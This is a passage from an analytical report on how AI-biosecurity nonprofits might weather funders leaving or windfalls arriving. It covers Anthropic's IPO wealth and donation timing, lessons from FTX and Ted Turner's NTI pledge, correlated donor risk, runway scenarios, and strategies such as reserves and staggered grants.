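| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $74 billion | $94 billion |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | $21 billion | $27 billion |
| Company match | $46 billion | $49 billion | $62 billion |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | $119 billion | $151 billion |

The fund's stake lost about $20 billion in value between the first trade and the close on November 23, the third day of trading. That is more than 130 times what Coefficient Giving gave to biosecurity in the first eight months of 2026.

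### When the money could arrive

Most Anthropic employees face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which would end around May 17, 2027, though it could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the lock-up ends. The founders can sell or give away some of their shares at about the same time, but may have to hold the rest until November 18, 2027. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable.

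A few employees could have given earlier. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares privately, according to Transformer. But buyers reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell, because many thought the company would soon be worth more.

Money in donor-advised funds could take much longer to reach grantees. Anthropic recently pledged $50 million to such a fund at the San Francisco Foundation, to support Bay Area nonprofits through 2027. The first grants, to a food bank and three other local causes, totaled $500,000, or 1% of the pledge. A food bank can use money at once, but a donor who wants to support biosecurity may first spend a year learning the field.

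Experts disagree about how fast Anthropic's employees will give. Adam Nash expects them to give sooner than earlier generations did. He runs Daffy, one of the companies that provide Anthropic's employees with donor-advised funds. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also expects AI donors to feel more urgency, but told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe." David Callahan, who founded Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy. A slow start seems more likely, because Nash has a product to sell and the record of earlier fortunes supports Callahan. But the match has probably persuaded many employees to commit shares before they had any cash to give.

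Some organizations need money before May 2027, when most employees can sell their shares. The DNA-screening consortium that sought $162,500 in 2026 had enough money to last until December of that year. If it closes or loses its staff, a large gift in summer 2027 won't easily restore it.

Jeff Kaufman, who directs SecureBio's outbreak-detection work, made the related argument in December 2025 that if a lot of money will soon reach the charities a donor cares about, the donor's own money does more good now. Suppose a group has $2 million this year and expects $10 million next year. A gift of $200,000 would raise this year's budget by 10% but next year's by only 2%. Given this year, it could also pay for the hiring that lets the group use the larger sum well. The advice is also fairly safe, because the early gift would still be useful if the $10 million never came.

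Other donors who read that Anthropic's founders will give away $112 billion may instead assume that biosecurity groups no longer need help, and give elsewhere. Nobody appears to have measured whether this is happening, but if it is, the listing has so far cost these groups money.

### How much is meant for biosecurity

Neither Anthropic nor its founders appear to have set aside any of this money for biosecurity, and the employees have not published a plan for theirs. When Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund, it said the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or payments to specific groups of people. Its main example was helping workers who lose out because of AI.

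Other people want the money too. Elon Musk urged Anthropic to give shares to the public, and pledged shares in his company SpaceX to every American child. *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026) reports that Anthropic would not say whether its fund would do something similar. Paying even $200 to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $68 billion, nearly the whole fund at the offer price.

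Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, connected the founders' pledge to inequality in a January 2026 essay, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society." At least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children. Amodei has worried about biological weapons for years and told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI might soon help people make them. A large gift from him to biosecurity would not be surprising, but he doesn't appear to have promised one.

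AI-company employees may be the most promising donors for AI-biosecurity organizations. Many have ties to effective altruism, which has supported biosecurity for a decade, and nearly 30 registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, has written that his colleagues could become major donors to nonprofits that review AI companies' safety claims. These nonprofits could include groups that test models for biological risks, though METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would refuse gifts from some Anthropic employees.

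But effective altruism also supports many other causes. The philosopher Peter Singer sees the new wealth as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animals and has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. Coefficient Giving is already spending more in anticipation of the new money, most clearly in global health. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work in future.

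The percentage of donations that goes to biosecurity matters at least as much as the stock price. At a stock price of $87.64, employees' pledges and matches are worth about $70 billion. Selling at that price and spending the money evenly over 20 years would provide $3.5 billion a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose advisers have similar concerns, gave about 7% of its 2025 grants to biosecurity. At that percentage, biosecurity would receive $245 million a year, probably more than Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants in 2026. It would receive $35 million a year at 1% and $3.5 million at 0.1%, the latter about as much as SecureBio's 2025 grant for outbreak detection.

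Organizations also need time to prepare for large sums. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, spent months identifying what would stop it from growing, then arranged a supply of cheap phones so that more people could receive its transfers. A biosecurity group would need to recruit more trained specialists, which is harder.

### Whether this is another FTX

Some nonprofits remember when FTX's fortune was supposed to transform their budgets. Anthropic is a much sounder business than FTX turned out to be. According to Sataua, its revenue for the first six months of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025. Kaufman argued that because Anthropic's employees earned their shares lawfully, charities would not face clawbacks of their donations even if the whole AI industry collapsed.

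He is very probably right about the employees' own shares. Anthropic loses nothing when an employee gives shares away, so its creditors would have no claim on the gift. The match and the Public Benefit Fund are different because they come from the company. As FTX's grantees learned, a bankrupt donor's estate can try to recover gifts from the previous two years. Anthropic's estate would have a weak claim to the match, because a company that issues new shares gives up nothing its creditors could have used. It would have a stronger claim to cash given shortly before a failure. Creditors could also claim whatever remained in the Public Benefit Fund, since Anthropic owns it.

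For now, Anthropic looks unlikely to fail. According to Zinner, it expects to net about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private share sale. It has also made about $900 billion in multi-year commitments, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the year after September 2026. If its revenue stopped growing, these commitments could endanger the company, but shareholders would probably see the problem years before any bankruptcy.

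FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and its estate sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million, which went toward repaying customers, according to Fortune (2025). The rise in Anthropic's value is therefore part of the reason FTX's creditors recovered so much.

In both cases, a large amount of giving depends on the value of one company. The Future Fund's grantees also suffered because they made plans around money they had not received. Someone who takes a job today because they are sure Anthropic's employees will fund it next year runs the same risk, and could lose the job if the share price falls, even if no one commits fraud.

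### Ted Turner and the Nuclear Threat Initiative

An older case is closer to Anthropic's. In January 2001 Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, started NTI with former senator Sam Nunn and pledged it $250 million over five years. He was to pay in shares of AOL Time Warner, formed that same month when an internet company merged with a media company. Turner owned the shares lawfully, and AOL Time Warner had millions of paying customers.

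The shares traded at about $47 when the merger closed and fell below $10 in July 2002. The company reported a loss of nearly $99 billion for that year, mostly because it wrote down the value of its businesses. Turner had most of his wealth in the stock and lost billions.

The effect of such a fall in the share price on a grantee depends on how the donor worded the pledge. If Turner had handed over the whole $250 million at the start as shares priced at $47, NTI would have received about 5.3 million shares, and if it had kept them, they would have been worth less than $54 million at the low point. A pledge of $50 million a year in cash value is safer for the grantee, but each payment takes about 1.1 million of the donor's shares at $47 and 5 million at $10, so a donor who is losing a fortune has good reason to ask for more time. Only a grantee that received shares early and sold them at once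 would have avoided both risks.

NTI survived and found other supporters. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million through it, restricted to an international nuclear fuel bank. NTI's biosecurity program has since received support from Open Philanthropy, Sentinel Bio and OpenAI. But NTI had a respected former senator raising money for it, and a research group with four staff and no prominent supporters would have found the same loss much harder to survive.

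If Anthropic's shares fell by 80% from their price on November 23, the Public Benefit Fund would still hold about $15 billion. One percent of that would equal Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants in the first eight months of 2026. A crash like AOL Time Warner's could ruin a group that had counted on a certain number of shares, but Anthropic's donors as a whole could still support biosecurity generously if they wanted to.

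### Donors who own the same shares

Donors whose fortunes all depend on Anthropic are not really independent of one another, and some of biosecurity's existing donors had already invested in the company.

Tuna and Moskovitz were among Anthropic's earliest investors. According to Pollard, their spokesperson told The New York Times that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit. The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether the money will support Coefficient Giving's grants. The newspaper expected the stake to be worth billions of dollars. Moskovitz worries that Anthropic and AI in general are advancing too quickly for society to control, according to the article's opening, quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment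 round in 2021, but it is unclear how much he still owns.

An AI-biosecurity organization could soon have grants from Coefficient Giving, Tallinn, an Anthropic employee's donor-advised fund and the Public Benefit Fund. All four might have less to give after the same bad quarter for AI companies, even though they look like a diverse group of donors. The organization may not know it has this shared risk, because donors can give anonymously through donor-advised funds.

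Suppose each of four donors has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that all four stop in the same year is one in 10,000. If they would stop only because of a crash in shares they all own, the chance is one in ten. Most real cases lie between these extremes. Funding from *n* donors whose giving is equal in size and variability is as stable as funding from *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) unrelated donors, where *r* is the correlation between any two donors' giving. With a correlation of 0.5, four donors provide the same stability as 1.6 unrelated donors.

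The true correlation is probably well below 1 for Good Ventures, which has other wealth from Facebook, and much higher for an employee whose savings are nearly all in Anthropic. Having several such donors still helps if one of them loses interest in biosecurity or falls out with the grantee. Adding the OpenAI Foundation also somewhat reduces the risk from a fall in Anthropic's share price, but investors who lose faith in AI would probably sell shares in both companies.

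Another problem for AI-biosecurity organizations is that this money could shrink in an emergency. If AI models become much more capable, Anthropic's shares will probably rise along with the biological risk, so more money would be available when it is needed. But if someone used an AI model to cause an outbreak, the shares of every AI company might collapse just as governments and nonprofits needed emergency funding.

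Donors can remove much of this shared risk by selling their shares. Once a donor-advised fund sells its Anthropic shares and buys a mix of other investments, a fall in Anthropic's share price no longer reduces what it can grant. Donors who believe Anthropic will keep growing may not want to sell, and if they are right, waiting will leave them with more to give. A grantee that can't survive a bad year should ask these donors to sell enough now to cover the next two or three years of its grant, and to pay that part early.

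## What the precedents imply for AI-biosecurity organizations

The earlier exits suggest a simple argument:

1. AI-biosecurity organizations depend on a few donors.
2. Donors like these have left similar fields.
3. When they left, replacement funding came late or covered only part of the loss.
4. So AI-biosecurity organizations should prepare for a funder exit.

The argument holds up fairly well, but the exit it gives most reason to expect is a narrowing, not a complete departure.

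### Testing the argument

The field depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, but some organizations depend on it less than others. Grantable's *Securebio Inc*, a profile compiled from US tax filings, lists eight grantmakers that gave SecureBio $4.6 million in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures gave 42% of this, the Aphorism Foundation 25% and Founders Pledge 19%, which is about as concentrated as funding from 3.5 equal-sized donors. By 2026, after the OpenAI Foundation's grant, the equivalent figure for SecureBio's largest recent grants was only about 1.5. Winning a very large grant seems to have left SecureBio more dependent on one donor than it was as a smaller group. The comparison is rough because tax filings appear late and miss some income. Two of the eight grantmakers also run donor-advised funds, so outsiders can't tell whose money they passed on.

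IBBIS, which hosts the DNA-screening consortium, seems to depend much less on Coefficient Giving, since its known funding comes mainly from Founders Pledge, Sentinel Bio and members' fees. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is harder to judge because it is part of a university and files no tax return of its own. Open Philanthropy's grant list includes $86,981 for the center's training program for scholars, $141,222 for a fellowship at the Council on Strategic Risks and $400,000 to Rutgers University for discussions on governing the life sciences. If Coefficient Giving left, all three grantees would lose a supporter at once, though none would necessarily close.

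The record of exits may exaggerate the risk of losing a funder, because funders commission final evaluations only when they leave. The five funders that started N Square around 2014 are a slightly fairer sample. Three of them left within about ten years, counting Skoll, whose fund closed. At that rate, each funder had roughly a 9% chance of leaving in any year, or about a one-in-four chance of leaving during a three-year grant. Five funders are far too few for a reliable rate, and these five came together partly because their field was already shrinking.

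Funders also sometimes return. The Carnegie Corporation had left bioweapons work by 2013. In September 2026, Brown Pandemic Center's *Backed by an Award from the Andrew Carnegie Foundation* (2026) announced the next group of fellows in a program to reduce biological threats in Africa. The Andrew Carnegie Foundation is probably the same grantmaker under another name. If so, it returned after more than a decade, which is longer than most grantees could wait.

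The precedents best support the claim that replacement funding comes late and is only partial. Nearly half of MacArthur's core grantees found some new money, but most of the ten still doubted they could carry on as before. When the FTX Future Fund collapsed, its grantees could at least apply to Open Philanthropy. Biosecurity organizations might fare worse if Coefficient Giving left, because they would have no private biosecurity funder of similar size to turn to. The OpenAI Foundation could afford to replace Coefficient Giving, but its published plans favor physical defenses and detection over policy work.

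### What is different this time

The nuclear field was losing funding before MacArthur left, while funding for biosecurity is growing quickly. In its 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving said it wanted to "spend more and spend faster" on biological threats because they were becoming more urgent. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced any exit from the field.

Good Ventures also looks eager to give. On November 30, Reid (2026) wrote in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to speed up their giving, and announced commitments that brought the three-year total to $4.5 billion. This is good evidence that they are not short of money, but much weaker evidence about biosecurity funding, because all of that money is for global health. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have made a comparable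 public promise to biosecurity for 2027 or 2028. In 2024, Good Ventures narrowed what it funded even though it expected its total giving to rise.

The new AI fortunes are another difference, but experienced people disagree about how much effect they will have. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion in new funding and calls it speculative. Geneva Global, in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), describes similar excitement about earlier waves of giving and expects this one to be less transformative than people think. Two advisers to technology donors, writing in Fortune (2026), call the follow-through on the Giving Pledge, a 2010 promise by very rich people to donate most of their wealth, underwhelming. They blame the difficulty of giving large sums away, which is the problem they help clients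 solve. All three pieces predate Anthropic's listing.

Coefficient Giving therefore looks unlikely to leave biosecurity completely in the next year or two, and much more likely to narrow what it funds. Good Ventures has narrowed its funding before, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving gave far-UVC and sequencing for unknown pathogens a lower priority even as its biosecurity grants more than doubled. An organization has more reason to worry that its main donor will lose interest in its particular kind of work than that the donor will stop supporting biosecurity by 2028.

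### One organization under four exits

Suppose an organization spends $5 million a year, of which one donor gives $3 million and other donors give $2 million. It also has $2 million in reserve. The table shows how long it could continue if it kept spending at the same rate, its other donors stayed, and it could use the whole reserve for any purpose.

| Exit | Income lost per year | Reserve available | Runway |
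|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden stop | $3 million | $2 million | 8 months |
| Sudden stop, and the organization returns the last 90 days' payments | $3 million | $1.25 million | 5 months |
| Planned withdrawal, with two-thirds of former support | $1 million | $2 million | 24 months |
| Narrowing that removes $0.5 million a year | $0.5 million | $2 million | 48 months |

The donor normally pays $250,000 a month, so returning 90 days of payments would cost about $750,000. If a bankrupt donor's estate recovered two years of gifts instead, the total would be $6 million, more than any ordinary reserve would cover.

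Under the planned withdrawal, the organization can operate for 24 months only if the reduced payments last that long. If they stop after a year, it will have $1 million left, which will run out four months later.

The figure for a narrowing could mislead a specialist group because it assumes that the donor drops only a small part of the organization's work. If the organization did only the work the donor dropped, it would lose the full $3 million. The groups affected by Good Ventures' narrowing had at least 14 months left on their grants, and with that much notice this organization would last 22 months.

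Five months of funding is probably not enough time for an organization to find a replacement funder. A full Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months, so the organization would run out of money before it got an answer. Eight months of funding would be enough only if it applied almost immediately and won a grant.

Cutting costs early extends an organization's runway more than cutting them late. After a sudden stop, a 20% cut at the end of the second month would extend the runway from eight months to eleven, while the same cut at the end of the sixth month would extend it only to nine. In practice, both extensions would be slightly shorter because dismissed staff usually need severance pay.

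The organization also has to decide, well before the money runs out, whether to close. If final salaries, the lease and the transfer of its work would cost $800,000 in an orderly closure, the organization must decide within five months after funding suddenly stops. If it also has to return 90 days' payments, it has less than two months.

### Which work has other payers

An organization's chances of finding replacement funding depend heavily on what it does. The ratings below are judgments based on who has paid for similar work.

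| Work | Possible payers if the main donor leaves | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting outbreaks | Health and defense agencies, OpenAI Foundation | Good |
| Respirators and clean indoor air | Hospitals, employers, national stockpiles, investors | Good |
| Screening DNA orders | DNA sellers, governments | Fair |
| Testing AI models on commission | AI developers, governments | Fair |
| Testing AI models independently | Other foundations | Poor |
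| Criticizing government or company policy | Other foundations, individual donors | Poor |
| Research too sensitive to publish | Governments, donors who already trust the team | Poor |

Governments already pay for detection. In 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security offered BioWatch grants for air monitoring, laboratory analysis and training, according to fundsforNGOs' *Applications open for BioWatch Grant Program 2026 (US)* (2026). But BioWatch has mostly looked for a short list of known agents, while SecureBio looks for anything unusual. SecureBio would therefore have to persuade officials to buy a different product. It says a system large enough to protect a country would cost significantly more than its current grant, and it hopes to show governments and donors what such a system would cost and deliver. University laboratories may find public money harder to get, since the National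 Institutes of Health made 7,400 fewer grants in fiscal year 2026 than the year before, according to CIDRAP's *NIH sees 7,400 fewer grants during fiscal year 2026*.

Protective equipment has ordinary customers, so investors may fund it too. Coefficient Giving invests in biosecurity companies as well as making grants. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, it plans to give any shares it receives to a malaria charity immediately, so that neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest by default. Proceeds from its shares in a successful respirator company would therefore pay for bed nets rather than refill the biosecurity budget. Customers also influence what a company makes. A hospital may want a comfortable mask for flu season, while a government preparing for an engineered pandemic needs one that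 still works after ten years in a warehouse.

Organizations that work on DNA screening could earn more if governments make screening compulsory. Members' fees equal only about a fifth of what the IBBIS consortium sought for its fastest 2027 plan. However, it expects new screening policies in the United States, Britain and the European Union within about a year. It has built test sets that show whether a seller's screening meets the consortium's standards, according to its request on Manifund. Sellers might pay to be tested if the law required them to pass, though the consortium would then be judging companies that pay its fees.

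Commissioned tests are easier to sell than independent ones, which may expose dangers that developers and governments would prefer to ignore. The industry's AI Safety Fund did pay SecureBio to test whether AI agents can perform tasks that could enable large-scale harm, as the Frontier Model Forum announced, but the fund has little money left. Groups that refuse developers' money to stay independent have even fewer options.

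Almost no one buys policy criticism. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that governments must justify their decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders, while philanthropists can support work that lacks wide appeal.

A team doing secret research also can't easily show anyone what it has achieved. SecureBio plans to hire consultants to attack its detection system and find gaps an attacker might exploit. The work is useful, but it would be foolish to publish the list of gaps to impress a new donor. A team like this should probably let two or three trusted funders see its results while it still has money, because a new funder will struggle to judge those results in an emergency.

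An organization that does both detection and policy work can move its detection team onto public contracts and keep its general operating support for policy work that nobody else will fund.

### What organizations can do

**Reserves** help in every kind of exit, but published accounts can overstate them. US accounting rules generally count an unconditional multi-year grant as income when the donor promises it, so reported assets can include money that hasn't arrived. SecureBio had $7.3 million in revenue and $4.3 million in expenses in 2024, according to Lucidodata, a site that compiles tax filings. Its assets rose by about 75% that year to $8.5 million, according to Grantable, equal to nearly two years of spending. In November 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $4 million over three years for SecureBio. If SecureBio recorded all of it that year, its other revenue was $3.3 million, less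 than it spent, and some of its assets were a promise from one of the donors whose exit a reserve is supposed to cover.

A more useful measure is the cash an organization can spend freely, divided by what its largest donor gives each year. The hypothetical organization would need $3 million in such cash to last twelve months if that donor suddenly stopped giving. Saving the extra $1 million over two years would take a tenth of its budget, which is a lot to divert from its work if the next few years are the most dangerous. Saving is probably still worthwhile for an organization with only eight months' runway, because it could otherwise close and be unable to help in later years.

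**Staggered grants** spread the dates on which an organization can lose money. Suppose the main donor gives the invented organization its $3 million a year as a single three-year grant and then decides never to renew it. The organization has 8 months if the donor decides just before a renewal, and 44 months if the donor decides just after one. With three overlapping grants of $1 million a year, one ending each year, the worst case improves to 18 months and the best case falls to 30.

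This works only if the donor stays solvent and keeps its word, because the donor's collapse would end all three grants at once. The dates also have to be far enough apart. Open Philanthropy recommended its two most recent known grants to SecureBio only three months apart, and the second supports a single program.

An endowment would end an organization's dependence on a donor if the donor gave up control of the money, but few donors will pay for one. At a spending rate of 5%, replacing $3 million a year takes $60 million, or 20 years of the donor's support at once. A fund that earned 4% and paid out $3 million a year for ten years would cost about $24 million. A ten-year fund also suits work on AI and biology better, because nobody knows which tests or defenses will matter in 2046, and an organization with permanent income can outlive its usefulness.

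**Earned income** has so far been small for the organizations whose financial figures are public. SecureBio's first order from NIST was worth about 8% of what it spent in 2024. Even with several such orders, donors would still have to cover most of its costs. Fees are useful mainly because they come from customers who want the work done regardless of what a foundation thinks of it.

**Mergers** save less than people hope. If the invented organization merged with a neighbor and saved $300,000 a year on accounting and management, that would cover a tenth of its loss after a sudden stop. If both had relied on the same keystone funder, the merged group would have an even larger shortfall. A small team is usually better off joining a host that has other income, as the Sloan-supported biosecurity center did at its hospital group. A host will want months to examine the team's contracts and staff,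 so the team should start talks while it can still pay its own salaries.

**Orderly closure** is sometimes the right choice, but it takes more care in biosecurity than in most fields. An organization may hold unpublished tests of dangerous skills, or know of ways to get past DNA screening. It has to pass these to someone trustworthy or destroy them. It should also find someone to maintain anything others rely on, such as the DNA consortium's classifications, which will go out of date if nobody updates them.

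Grantees can also ask their donors, before either side expects an exit, how much notice they would get, whether they could expect a final grant, and whether they could spend it freely. Most of Kibbe's interviewees concluded that a funder should plan the end from the start, and MacArthur Foundation staff later came to the same conclusion after the foundation's own exit. If a donor won't promise anything, the grantee should plan for the eight-month case.

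### Growing too fast

A temporary windfall can endanger an organization more than losing its main donor. Suppose an organization with a $5 million annual budget and a $2 million reserve keeps all its existing donors and receives an extra $5 million a year for two years. It hires quickly and doubles its spending to $10 million a year. When the extra money ends, it is short by $5 million a year, and its reserve lasts less than five months.

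SecureBio faces a version of this problem. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million is four times what SecureBio spent in 2024, and SecureBio has described its plans only for the next year. Some of the money will go to sequencing supplies, which reduces the danger because SecureBio can stop buying supplies more easily than it can dismiss people who moved across the country to join it.

In a September 2026 call for new global health funds, Coefficient Giving described its increased giving in that area as "a temporary surge". It doesn't appear to have said the same of biosecurity, and a biosecurity group about to hire ten people should ask the funder whether its biosecurity giving is temporary too.

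More money also doesn't immediately produce more capable people. Scharfman and Strahle expect large waves of new funding, but write that the teams to set up the necessary defenses do not yet exist. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* repeats a prediction that AI wealth will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it, and describes the technology industry's record with windfalls as mixed. The DNA consortium told donors it could absorb up to $75,000 beyond its fastest plan, an unusually modest amount.

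Others think nonprofits can handle far more money. MacKenzie Scott has given more than $26 billion to existing nonprofits since 2019, and another article in Fortune (2026) cites a three-year study of her gifts as evidence that recipients can use large sums well. This is encouraging, but the comparison with SecureBio is imperfect because Scott's gifts are unrestricted. Her recipients can save half of a gift, while SecureBio has to spend its new grant on detection.

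Waiting to grow until new funding looks permanent is also risky, because an organization may miss the years when it could do the most good. Coefficient Giving says that people with exciting biosecurity proposals are often too slow to ask for money, and Reid argues that organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use much larger sums.

A sensible compromise is to accept temporary money without taking on permanent costs. The organization can buy equipment, hire for fixed terms and tell new staff how long the money will last. If it spread the same $10 million over five years, its annual spending would be $7 million instead of $10 million, and its reserve would last twelve months after the money ended. A donor who expects the greatest danger within two years may reasonably insist on faster spending. In that case, the organization should ask the donor to pay for the eventual layoffs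 as well as the hiring.
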